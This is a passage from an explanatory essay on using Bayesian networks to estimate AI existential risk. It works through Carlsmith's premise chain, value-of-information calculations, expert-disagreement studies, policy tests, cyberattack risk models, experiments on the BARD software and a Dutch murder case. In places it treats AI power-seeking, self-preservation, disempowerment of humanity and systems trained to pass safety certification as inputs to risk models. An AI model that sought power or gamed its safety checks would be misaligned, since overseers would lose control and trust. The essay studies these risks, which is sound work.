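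Kauk also asks whether AI systems are beginning to understand their own abilities, which could give recent models' estimates some independent basis. Newer models' estimates differ less from one another, which would fit this explanation, but the models may also agree because they share more training data. One possible test is to train a model without published risk estimates and see whether it still arrives at a similar figure. Claude Opus 5.5 helped Kauk with the coding, data analysis and writing, and Kauk checked all its output.

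Translation is less prone to this problem than asking a model for its opinion, because a person can compare the translation with the original. Anyone can look up whether Carlsmith thought alignment was 68% likely to be difficult, whereas a bare "10%" from a model gives no grounds to inspect. This protection depends on somebody checking, and if AMTAIR extracts networks from hundreds of papers, as Meyer hopes, people will be able to check only a sample. A second language model could check the rest for arithmetic mistakes, but it would be less useful for finding biased readings if it shares the first model's views.

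## What a finished network is used for

People who build networks of AI risk hope to learn which inputs matter most, where experts disagree and which policies would help. To rank the inputs, they need a realistic range for each one. They can compare experts only if the experts accept the same nodes, and they can test a policy only if the arrows run from causes to effects.

### Which premises matter most

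In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller changes one input at a time and recalculates the answer. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends this to find which AI capability would be most dangerous if it advanced unexpectedly, and which defence would reduce the risk most.

The total in Carlsmith's chain is the product of the premises' probabilities, so multiplying any one of them by 1.1 multiplies the total by 1.1, from 5.14% to 5.65%. Halving any one halves the total. The premise's original probability and its place in the chain don't change this.

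Equal changes in percentage points have different effects on the total. Adding five points to the third or fifth premise, each at 40%, raises its probability by an eighth, which takes the total to 5.8%. Adding five points to the last premise, at 95%, takes the total to only 5.4%, and no further increase is possible because the premise is then at 100%. Making either the third or fifth premise certain would raise the total to 12.8%.

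In practice, the most important premise is the one whose probability could be wrong by the largest factor. Estimates from the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report are a rough guide to which premise that is. The last column shows how his 5.1% changes when we replace one of his numbers with theirs and keep the other five.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Total with this one change |
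|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| 2. Incentives are strong | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures occur | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
| 5. Humanity is disempowered | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

The fifth premise matters far more than the others because the two estimates differ by a factor of eight. Someone with time to investigate only one premise should probably ask how well societies would contain an AI system that had already done great damage. A better forecast of when APS systems become feasible would change the total much less, unless it showed they were very unlikely to be feasible by 2070.

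Changing one premise at a time can be misleading if several depend on the same thing. As an invented example, suppose international coordination is equally likely to be good or poor. The fourth and fifth premises have probabilities of 50% and 20% if it is good, and 80% and 52.5% if it is poor. The overall risk is still 5.1%, but it is 2.0% with good coordination and 8.3% with poor coordination. Changing either premise alone would not show the full effect of coordination.

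The rule about proportional changes also fails for this new node. Raising the probability of poor coordination by a tenth, from 50% to 55%, raises the total risk by only about 6%, to 5.5%. This is because good coordination also carries some risk, and its contribution to the total shrinks as good coordination becomes less likely.

### The value of an answer

Sensitivity analysis shows how far the overall estimate moves when an input changes, but it doesn't account for how likely we are to learn anything that would change the input. The value of information includes that likelihood. A question has a high value if its possible answers would change the estimate a lot and none of those answers is very unlikely.

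One way to calculate it uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an outcome with probability p,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is highest at 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. If U is the catastrophe and C is the event we ask about, the value of learning whether C happens is

H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U | C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U | not C)).

This is the uncertainty we have now minus the uncertainty we expect to have after hearing the answer. Dividing it by H(P(U)) gives the share of the uncertainty that we expect the answer to remove. Here are some results for Carlsmith's chain.

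| What we learn | Probability of "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether premise 1 holds | 65% | 7.9% | 0% | 11% |
| Whether premises 1 to 3 all hold | 20.8% | 24.7% | 0% | 43% |
| Whether premises 1 to 4 all hold | 13.5% | 38.0% | 0% | 56% |
| Whether premises 1 to 5 all hold | 5.4% | 95.0% | 0% | 95% |
| Whether coordination is poor | 50% | 8.3% | 2.0% | 5% |

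The later questions are more informative, but their answers come too late. By the time anyone knows that the fifth premise holds, humanity has already lost power. A modeller therefore needs questions that people can answer early and whose answers still help predict the final outcome.

The last row shows how hard those are to find. The risk of catastrophe is four times as high with poor coordination as with good, but learning which to expect removes only a twentieth of the uncertainty, because catastrophe is unlikely either way.

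An answer can also change someone's beliefs without helping them decide anything. Suppose a government would adopt a safety rule if the risk were above 1%. Learning whether coordination is good or poor would make no difference, since the risk is above the limit either way (2.0% or 8.3%). If the limit were 3%, news of good coordination would lead the government to drop the rule. Decision analysts often value information by how much it improves the decision, which requires knowing the options and their costs as well as the probabilities.

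### Asking experts for better questions

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether experts can supply these early questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees*. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network in which a few events each raise or lower the probability of one final outcome. In this study, the outcome was that AI causes the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

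The interviews lasted about an hour. Each participant gave a probability for the final outcome, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability substantially. Interviewers usually asked for warning signs at successive dates. They promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions. Staff then turned the experts' rough ideas into 75 questions precise enough to have a clear answer.

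Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the risk below 1%, spent about a minute on each question, and later around 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The team used these estimates to calculate the value of information. For comparison, the superforecasters also judged ten AI questions that the team had chosen, mostly for their popularity, from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

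Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For questions with later dates, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten popular questions.

Even the best questions removed little uncertainty. The top one, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response, removed 6.3% on average, and the best of the popular questions removed 0.28%. The top question was only slightly more informative than the invented question about coordination in Carlsmith's chain, which removed 5%.

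The comparison also set a low bar for the interviews. People on forecasting platforms choose questions they find interesting or important in themselves, and nobody had selected the popular ones for how informative they are about extinction. A harder test would compare the interviews with a quicker way to look for informative questions, such as asking a few forecasters to write some in an afternoon.

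The ranking of individual questions is less reliable than the overall result. The winning question had failed the first screening, and the team added it back later. A separate group of experts gave the second-highest score to a question the team had picked at random from the bottom half as a check. McCaslin and colleagues also found that one enthusiastic respondent could push a question up the list, and that every question had at least one respondent who would learn little or nothing from it. All the scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody will know whether they do until the events happen or fail to happen.

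Eleven experts who were worried about AI also answered some of the questions. Their average probability of extinction was 17%. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reproduces the tree for three of the events they found informative.

| Event | Probability | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems cut off many people in a country from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 37% | 31.6% | 14.3% |
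| By 2050, developers have to disable an AI that sought power, at a cost of over $5 million | 54% | 23.4% | 10.5% |
| By 2070, nobody has built an aligned AGI | 46% | 25.0% | 13.7% |

If these were one person's answers, the two risks in each row would average 17% when weighted by the probability of each outcome. The first row averages 20.7% (0.37 × 31.6 + 0.63 × 14.3) because the team averaged the experts' proportional changes and applied them to the group's 17%. Each expert may have been consistent, but the combined tree may not match any one expert's views.

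### Disagreements that survive the cruxes

The institute also tried to find cruxes between people with opposing views. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people. The worried participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The cruxes the participants found explained little of this gap.

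The same is true of the experts' tree. If the 2030 event in the first row does not happen, their average estimate falls from 17% to 14.3%, which is still more than a hundred times the sceptics' figure.

More discussion may not help much either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament that paid specialists and superforecasters to share their best arguments over four months. Neither group changed the other's views much.

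One explanation is that people disagree about AI in general, and their views on particular events follow from that. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work on AI or study it at graduate level and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

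A small network shows why someone can keep such an outlook despite a lot of evidence. Its first node is whether the "agent" outlook is right. If it is, AI has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe; if not, the risk is zero. The worried expert gives the agent outlook an 80% chance and the sceptic gives it 0.5%, so their risk estimates are 20% and about 0.1%, close to those of the two groups. Another node is a warning event by 2030, which has a 60% chance if the agent outlook is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. The two people agree on every arrow in the network and every probability they put into it except that of the agent outlook.

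| | Before | If the warning comes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert's risk estimate | 20.0% | 23.1% | 16.7% |
| Sceptic's risk estimate | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 19.9 | 22.7 | 16.6 |

The warning moves both people in the same direction and widens the gap between them. The sceptic has correctly tripled the probability of the agent outlook, but it started so low that it is still only 1.5%. Five such warnings, each independent of the others once the outlook is known, would be needed to bring the sceptic above 50%. So the event can inform both people and still be a poor way to settle their argument. McCaslin and colleagues therefore use a separate measure, the value of discrimination, for how much a question should change the disagreement between two forecasters.

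In this example, the two people can use the network to see exactly where they disagree, at the first node, and that no single event of this strength will settle the disagreement. They could then stop arguing about warning signs and compare their reasons for the 80% and the 0.5%, such as how they interpret the behaviour of current systems. But they could do this only because they already shared a network with the outlook as a node.

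Field's survey does not show that outlook causes the other beliefs. Only about one in ten of the people invited took part, and the beliefs may be correlated for other reasons. The least worried participants were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, and some of them may never have considered the arguments. Of all participants, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Carlsmith's point that power is useful for almost any objective. Unfamiliarity cannot explain the views of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who had debated the subject at length with worried experts.

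People may also break the question down differently. The essay *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends borrowing another person's structure, entering one's own probabilities and checking the result. If the result looks wrong, the borrower has to find the missing node or the arrow they reject, which may be easier than drawing a network from scratch.

Some disputes are about definitions or values rather than probabilities. *Why They Disagree* sorts the premises of the AI debate into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A forecast can help with the factual and causal premises. Two people who disagree about whether peaceful replacement by AI would be a catastrophe can assign different probabilities to Carlsmith's sixth premise even if they agree on every event.

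### Testing a safety certificate

*AMTAIR* illustrates the third use with a law that would require developers to prove a system is aligned before they deploy it. It puts the probability that people deploy a misaligned system at 70% without the law. It estimates that certification would be 80 to 90% effective and lowers that probability to between 10 and 20%. The risk of existential catastrophe then falls from about 5% to about 1.2%.

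The chapter attributes the 70% to "Carlsmith's original model", but none of his six premises gives the probability that a misaligned system is deployed. The closest is the fourth, at 65%, which combines deployment with more than a trillion dollars of damage. The 70% is the overall probability of deployment in AMTAIR's own network. The deployment node's parents are incentives and deception, so its table has no row for misaligned systems either.

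The chapter describes how a policy "might be evaluated" but does not show the network being run. The 1.2% is roughly what results if the risk is proportional to the probability of deployment, since reducing that probability from 70% to between 10 and 20% would reduce the risk from 5% to between 0.7 and 1.4%. But the chapter seems to use the law's failure rate as the new probability of deployment. A law that prevents 80 to 90% of dangerous deployments would reduce the probability from 70% to between 7 and 14%, and the risk to between 0.5 and 1.0%. The chapter bases the 80 to 90% on similar rules in other fields but does not name any.

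Scaling also treats deployment as a single decision that the law controls. Suppose the law leaves a 15% chance that a developer it covers deploys a misaligned system, and there is an independent 30% chance that a developer in another country does. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85 × 0.70 = 40.5%, which makes the risk 2.9%. The law is still worthwhile on these numbers, but it removes about two-fifths of the risk instead of three-quarters.

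When a network simply multiplies its factors together, a policy that cuts one factor by three-quarters cuts the total risk by three-quarters, whatever the other factors are. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% and someone who thinks it is 1% can therefore agree on the proportion. They may still disagree about whether the policy is worth adopting, because it removes 15 percentage points of risk by the first person's estimate and 0.75 by the second's.

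The most important input is the law's effect on deployment, and an essay is a poor source for it. A writer might observe that companies with independent safety audits seldom release dangerous systems, and a translator might then draw an arrow from audits to safer releases. But the same pattern can appear when audits have no effect. Suppose half of companies are careful, and 90% of those choose an audit and 10% release a dangerous system. Of the careless half, 10% choose an audit and 60% release a dangerous system.

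Among audited companies, 15% release a dangerous system, compared with 55% of the others. A law making audits compulsory would leave the overall rate at 35%, because it would change which companies are audited but not how careful they are. A modeller who tested the law using the arrow from audits to releases would wrongly predict a fall to 15%. To test the law correctly, the modeller needs a node for carefulness with arrows to both audits and releases, and evidence about how audits affect companies that did not choose them.

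The same problem is more obvious in conditional trees. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal or ask the experts which ones were, so the trees are suitable for deciding which events to watch but cannot show which to prevent. For example, the worried experts' estimate would rise to 31.6% if AI systems cut many people off from their money or the vote by 2030. A government that banned AI from controlling bank accounts might prevent that event without making anyone safer from extinction. The ban might even remove a warning that would have led to stricter rules.

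A policy may also change parts of the network it was not aimed at. Developers who need a certificate might train their systems to pass the test, which would make the test weaker evidence of safety. They might also spend more on alignment because they cannot sell a system without a certificate. *AMTAIR* allows for such effects in principle, and for new nodes such as a review board. It also suggests testing each policy in networks built from several experts' arguments. This would identify a policy that helps only if one expert is right, but if all the translators read correlations as causes, every network would contain the same mistake.

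### Narrower risks with more data

Recent work has moved towards risks that modellers can measure more easily, especially cyberattacks by people using AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published in December 2025 by the organisation SaferAI, builds a separate model for each of several scenarios. A scenario specifies who attacks, what they attack and how. The method then has the modeller:

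1. choose scenarios that represent a large part of the risk,
2. break each one into measurable quantities,
3. estimate the harm without AI,
4. choose indicators of what AI adds, such as scores on a test of hacking skills,
5. ask experts how those scores would change each quantity, and
6. combine the estimates by repeated random sampling.

The expected damage per year is the number of attackers, times the number of attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage if it does. For illustration, suppose 50 groups each make 200 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage. The expected damage is then $50 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 1.5%, the expected damage rises to $150 million, so AI adds $100 million. Carlsmith's estimate is also a product, but here investigators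 can count attacks and insurers can add up losses.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published in January 2026, starts from the safety policies of AI companies. Many companies promise extra safeguards once a model passes some level of danger, but define that level with words such as "meaningful" or "significant". A few give numbers, such as the AI company Magic, which refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. The Berkeley team proposes networks to estimate the probability of crossing such a threshold, but accepts that society still has to decide how much risk is too much.

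The team uses phishing as an example, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal information or money. Possible nodes include how convincing the messages are, how well attackers can personalise them, how much of the attack they can automate, and how many attacks occur. Researchers can test some of these directly. In one study the team cites, 54% of people clicked on links in messages that an automated AI system had researched and written, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing messages. Human experts did about as well as the AI system. A modeller can use these results in the network's probability tables instead of relying on people's guesses about a future society.

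Even here, the effect of AI is hard to isolate. An industry group recorded about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. The period begins more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, and attackers had other reasons to expand. Security companies, which supply much of the data, may also exaggerate threats their products address. The SaferAI team notes that there is still little data on harm directly traceable to AI.

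The main advantage of modelling cyberattacks is that they happen repeatedly. If a model predicts that AI will multiply losses by ten and they hardly change, the modellers know within a few years that something is wrong. There is no such record for checking a forecast of human extinction. The causal steps in a cyberattack are also better understood, because security researchers have spent decades describing how intruders get into computer networks and what stops them.

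The Berkeley team also suggests testing a network against past attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. A modeller could give a network only the evidence available before the campaign and check what probability it assigns to an attack of that kind. One campaign would provide little evidence of whether the probabilities were accurate, but repeating the check on hundreds of ordinary attacks would provide much more.

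## Whether people reason better with a network than without one

Nobody can check a network's forecast of human extinction, but experimenters can give people problems with known answers and see whether those who build a network do better.

### People working alone

The best direct evidence comes from experiments on BARD, software that researchers at Monash University in Australia and several British universities developed for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Nicholson and Korb (2020) present it as a system for people who have never built a Bayesian network. Users list the variables, draw arrows between them, fill in the probability tables and query the network.

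Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, tested a single-user version of BARD with 59 volunteers from University College London's participant pool. Their average age was 27, and 37 had a degree. Twenty-nine used BARD, and the other 30 wrote their answers in blank Word documents. Everyone had two and a half hours for each of three long problems, worked under exam conditions and could win cash prizes. Nine markers from outside the project scored the reports against a list of correct answers and points that a good explanation should include.

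| Marks counted | With BARD | With Word | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All marks, including those for explanations | 48% | 32% | 0.85 |
| Answers to the direct questions only | 48% | 20% | 1.62 |

The effect size here is Glass's delta, the difference between the two averages divided by the control group's standard deviation. If the control group's scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.85 means the average BARD user scored higher than about 80% of the control group, and an effect of 1.62 means higher than about 95%.

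These are large effects, though BARD users still missed more than half the marks. The published 95% interval for the first effect, 0.53 to 1.17, is too narrow. Its width is about what one would expect if 177 different people had written one report each, but 59 people wrote three each. A second analysis that accounted for this still found a clear difference (p < 0.001).

Some of the gain may come from the training rather than from using BARD. BARD users had three and a half hours of training, which covered how to identify causes and estimate conditional probabilities. The control group had an hour and a half of general advice, such as to consider how reliable each source is. A third group that took the BARD course and then worked with pen and paper would have helped to separate the two effects.

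### Teams against individuals

*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) tested the full system, which adds teamwork. The study randomly assigned 256 people either to one of 25 BARD teams or to work alone with Google's office software. Team members first built their own networks, then saw and discussed each other's work and revised their own. This process is a version of the Delphi method, in which people exchange views anonymously so that rank and personality have less influence. A facilitator chosen from the team normally submitted the team's report.

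The training was closer to equal this time. Team members took a two-hour online course, and the individuals learned pen-and-paper methods that could in principle solve every problem exactly. Both groups could attend webinars that went through the solutions to earlier problems.

| Problem | Marks earned by BARD teams | Marks earned by individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | 57% | 27% |
| Kernel Error, part 1 | 47% | 23% |
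| Kernel Error, part 2 | 62% | 18% |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 23% | 10% |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 34% | 19% |

The effect sizes were 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4 for the three problems. For comparison, Korb and colleagues cite a review of argument mapping, in which students draw the structure of an argument without probabilities. In that review, a one-semester course in argument mapping improved critical thinking scores by at most about 0.6 standard deviations compared with other courses.

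But this experiment compares groups that have a network with individuals who do not, and working in a group is itself an advantage. About five members of each team took part in a typical week. Suppose five people work separately with ordinary software and submit the best of their reports. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which is more than half the largest effect in the experiment. Real teams cannot always tell which report is best, but they can also combine the good points of several. Korb and colleagues did not test teams without BARD, partly for lack of resources. They thought such teams were highly unlikely to have beaten the BARD teams. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the gain was due to the networks.

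They also argue that teamwork adds to the software's benefit, because the average effect was twice as large as in the experiment with individuals. The scores barely support this. BARD teams earned 41% of the marks, less than the 48% that individuals earned with BARD in London. The effect was larger because the control group scored much lower, 17% compared with 32% in London. The London volunteers worked in a laboratory for prizes and may have been more able, so the two experiments are hard to compare.

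An earlier experiment by the same project provides better evidence that sharing work helps. People who had drawn the arrows for a problem saw several other diagrams, presented as their teammates' work, and then revised their own. The revised diagrams were closer to the correct one, with effect sizes between 0.5 and 1.3. However, the experimenters had selected the diagrams people were shown in advance and supplied the list of variables.

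About half of the participants in each condition of the team experiment dropped out. Those who stayed were probably more confident, although Korb and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that this favoured the teams. IARPA had planned a larger independent trial of BARD and three rival systems, but so many volunteers left that it produced no usable data. BARD's developers ran all the successful tests themselves, on problems they describe as ideally suited to Bayesian networks. Nyberg, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) limit the claim to "suitable problems" in a later description of the system, also called *BARD*.

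### Mistakes that a network prevents

Psychologists on the project built two of the three team problems, Kernel Error and Cyberattack, around common mistakes. The third, Smoking and Cancer, was easier and partly meant as training. Kernel Error tests explaining away, where finding one cause of an event should lower the probability of a rival cause. Korb and colleagues report that people have trouble making this adjustment correctly. BARD's advantage on Kernel Error grew in the second part, which introduced this difficulty.

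Cyberattack tests whether people notice that two pieces of evidence share a source of error. Most cases fall between full independence and mere copying. Suppose a claim has a probability of 20%, and a test gives a positive result 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One positive result raises the probability to 50%, and an independent second one raises it to 80%. If the second test copies the first result half of the time and is otherwise independent, a second positive result raises the probability to only 60%. Korb and colleagues say that even people who have the exact figures find this hard to work out. However, BARD's advantage did not grow in the second, harder part of Cyberattack.

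The London experiment also included a problem called Black Site, which tests for the zero-sum fallacy. People who make this mistake assume that evidence can support one explanation only at the expense of its main rival. Suppose an AI company's secrets have leaked, and an outside hacker, a dishonest employee and an accident are equally likely explanations. Investigators then find that the access records are missing. If the records had a 60% chance of being missing under either of the first two explanations and a 10% chance under the third, the probabilities of a hacker and of a dishonest employee both rise from 33% to 46%. Someone who compares only those two may dismiss the missing records as irrelevant.

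People also often neglect base rates. In the small AGI example from *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, someone who forgot that AGI may not be feasible would answer 80% instead of 24%. The same essay warns against miss-rate neglect, failing to ask how likely an event would be if the supposed cause were absent. A conditional probability table has a row for that case, so the modeller has to consider it.

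Korb and colleagues compare a network to a calculator. It prevents mistakes in combining beliefs, but it cannot correct the beliefs that people enter. In the team experiment, the problem texts supplied the probabilities, because otherwise the problems would have had no undisputed correct answers. Participants had to find the variables in the text, connect them properly and copy in the numbers. Korb and colleagues list estimating probabilities among the main things still to test. They did not score the teams' networks, so it is unclear whether teams with better networks wrote better reports.

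### Breaking a question into parts

A network also replaces one hard question with several smaller ones. In experiments published in 1994, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested this step on its own by asking people to estimate quantities either directly or by multiplying estimates of the parts. Breaking the question down improved estimates when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but often made them worse for more ordinary quantities.

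A calculation shows how both results are possible. Suppose a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of ten, and the same quantity is the product of three others. If people are typically wrong by a factor of two about each of those, and their errors are independent, some errors cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3 (2 to the power √3). If they are typically wrong by a factor of five about each, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 16, which is worse than guessing directly. If the errors are not independent, they may not cancel, and three errors of a factor of two in the same direction make the product wrong by a factor of eight.

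Breaking a question down therefore helps when people know more about the parts than about the whole, which is doubtful for some parts of the argument about AI risk. Carlsmith and the superforecasters who reviewed his report differed by a factor of five on the overall risk, but by a factor of eight on whether AI systems that had already done great damage would go on to disempower humanity. The narrower question does not look easier than the overall one, although these figures measure disagreement rather than accuracy, since nobody knows the right answers.

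A much larger body of research seems to support formal methods. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions, such as which patients would recover, with those of simple statistical formulas that used the same kind of information. The formulas usually did at least as well. William Grove and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2000 after reviewing more than a hundred such comparisons. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer from the same facts, while a tired clinician may not.

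A network shares that consistency, but most of the formulas had another advantage. Statisticians had fitted the weights to past cases with known outcomes, so a factor that didn't help to predict recovery received little weight. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that formulas that gave every factor equal weight also did well. This fitting therefore matters less than one might think, which is encouraging for anyone who has to guess the numbers in a network. But Dawes could check the equal-weight formulas against outcomes, and they used factors that experience had already connected with the outcome. People who build a network of AI catastrophe have no past cases with which to choose the factors, fit the weights or test the result.

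### One killing in three formats

Criminal cases are closer to arguments about AI risk than puzzles are, because the evidence is mixed, most of the probabilities are matters of opinion, and often nobody learns the answer for certain. Around 2019 the journal *Topics in Cognitive Science* collected several analyses of one Dutch case, each using a different method.

*Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities* describes the case of a woman who went with her husband to woods near the village of Simonshaven in August 2009 and died after a violent attack there. When the police arrived, they found the husband shaking and spattered with blood, with a wound on his forehead. He said a man had jumped out of the bushes and attacked them. The trial court convicted him. By the time of his appeal, another man had confessed to killing two women in the same area, also after jumping out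 of the bushes. The appeal court still found the charge against the husband proven.

Fenton, Neil and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks*, built a network of the case. Four people drafted their own versions and then merged them, which took about 24 person-hours in total. They used "idioms", ready-made pieces that recur in legal arguments. One idiom connects a fact, a witness's report of it and the witness's credibility. They then added the evidence in stages.

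| Evidence added | Probability that the husband did it |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| He had a motive and the physical ability | 21% |
| Associates said he owned that type of gun, and a witness saw a car where he might have dumped it | 53% |
| Forensic evidence about a gun | 93% |
| A witness saw the couple in their car when he said they were walking | 96% |
| The police handled the scene badly and found nobody in the bushes | 80% |
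| Evidence about the other man | 46% |
| The other man did not fit the husband's description of the attacker | 74% |

The final figure is below the 95% that Fenton and colleagues use as one possible standard for proof beyond reasonable doubt. The last item in the table more than triples the odds of guilt, from about 0.85 to 2.8, so a court that followed this analysis would need to examine closely how well a man with a head wound could describe his attacker.

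Van Koppen and Mackor (2020), in *A Scenario Approach to the Simonshaven Case*, compare the two stories instead. They ask whether each story is complete and consistent, whether it fits what people know about the world, and which facts it explains better than its rival does. The husband's story seemed unlikely at first. Partners or former partners commit 52% of killings of women in the Netherlands, while men who jump out of bushes to kill strangers without robbing or raping them are extremely rare. But the husband told his story at once, before anybody knew of such a killer, and one then turned up in the same woods. Because such killers are so rare, the later murders strongly supported his story. Police also found a map in this man's house marking places where he had dug pits to hide things, and there was a pit near the crime scene. Van Koppen and Mackor conclude that the husband's story explains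 these findings much better than the prosecution's does.

They also criticise the trial court for counting the victim's blood on her husband's shoes as evidence of guilt. He would have been close to her in either story, so the blood did not favour one over the other. It might have mattered if he had said that a falling branch killed her. A network would also treat the blood as neutral if the modeller gave it the same probability under both stories, but comparing the stories leads to that conclusion without any numbers.

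Prakken (2020), in *An Argumentation-Based Analysis of the Simonshaven Case*, diagrammed the case as about a dozen arguments that support and attack one another. Under his rules, an analyst accepts an argument only after rejecting everything that defeats it. Where two arguments defeat each other and neither is clearly stronger, the analyst may accept either one, so there can be several consistent ways to decide which arguments to accept. The argument for guilt is accepted in some of these and rejected in others. Prakken calls such a claim "defensible", and concludes that on his analysis a conviction is not justified.

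In Prakken's diagram, the result depends on three questions: whether the case that the other man was the attacker is strong enough to withstand the case against it, whether the police properly looked for traces of somebody else, and whether the husband's odd behaviour afterwards makes sense if he was innocent. Prakken can also list which combinations of answers would justify a conviction. This analysis uses no probabilities, and it is useful to a judge who has to explain a decision.

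All three analyses give reasons to doubt the conviction. However, the researchers had discussed the case with each other at workshops, so their analyses were not independent, and their agreement doesn't show that the courts were wrong.

The formats differ most clearly in how they treat the poor police work. Officers guarding the scene heard noises in the bushes and did not investigate. In the network, the poor handling of the scene makes it less surprising that nobody found an attacker, which helps lower the probability of guilt from 96% to 80%. Prakken makes the quality of the search one of the deciding questions but can't say how much it matters. Van Koppen and Mackor argue that the failure should not count against the husband, but admit they have not found a way to include it in their comparison.

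### What the analysts said against each other

The mathematician Ronald Meester, who advises Dutch courts on statistics, wrote the sharpest criticism of the network. In *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court* (Meester, 2019), he argues that two teams working separately on the same case would produce vastly different networks. His one example was an unpublished network of the Simonshaven case by Christian Dahlman, which looked nothing like the one by Fenton and colleagues. The four drafts behind the Fenton network had been reasonably consistent, but the people who drew them up all used the same idioms.

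Fenton and colleagues checked their result by changing each of the 99 numbers in their network in turn. Only seven could lift the probability of guilt above 95% on their own, so they concluded that the subjective numbers mattered less than critics feared. Meester replied that this tests only one network, not the others that people might have drawn. Changing one number at a time also misses cases where several are wrong together. Fenton and colleagues report that if only ten people had been in the woods, the probability of guilt would be just over 95%. They later came to think that their model had assumed too many people.

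Meester also objected to the numbers. Some evidence comes with a well-founded figure. In a textbook case from Fenton and colleagues, a suspect is one of 10,000 people on an island, and a DNA test wrongly matches one innocent person in a thousand. A match makes the odds that the suspect left the DNA 1,000 times higher, which raises the probability from 0.01% to about 9%. In his published analysis of Simonshaven, Dahlman multiplied many such factors, and for one bundle of evidence he simply estimated a factor of five. Meester asked why it should not be two or 25. Dutch courts had rejected Bayesian reports on whole cases at least five times in a few years, and Meester feared that they would become suspicious of sound calculations too.

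Fenton and colleagues answer that judges and jurors have to make the same judgements anyway, and that putting numbers on those judgements at least lets other people challenge them. Meester accepts part of this. He grants that a network guarantees a consistent mathematical model, unlike a list of separately chosen factors. He also uses Bayesian reasoning in his own casework to help courts with the logic, but he gives numbers only when they have a sound basis.

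The other formats have problems too. Prakken admits that a different analyst might well draw different arguments, and that a fairly minor point can change the status of the whole case because an argument either defeats another or does not. He also sets aside some evidence that he finds unconvincing. Van Koppen and Mackor accept that their criteria are not very precise, but doubt that formal analyses of whole cases lead to better decisions. Di Bello (2019), in *Plausibility and Reasonable Doubt in the Simonshaven Case*, objects that neither the stories nor the arguments clearly explain what makes a claim plausible, so neither explains when doubt is reasonable. A court using a network could set a threshold such as 95%, but the result would still depend on how reliable the network's probability is.

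Nobody knows the truth about Simonshaven independently of the evidence, so nobody can say which format came closest to it. Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Methods for Scenario Reasoning using Bayesian Networks*, avoided this difficulty with a computer simulation in which they knew the true probabilities. They compared several ways of putting rival stories into one network. All did well when the stories covered every possibility. When the stories left out possibilities, some methods gave inaccurate probabilities, but a method that builds each story out of separate events still worked well. Fenton and colleagues had considered only two suspects in the Simonshaven case, although somebody at their workshop suggested that a professional criminal might have attacked the couple. The simulation involved no human modellers, so it did not test how well people use the methods.

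### How much of this applies to AI risk

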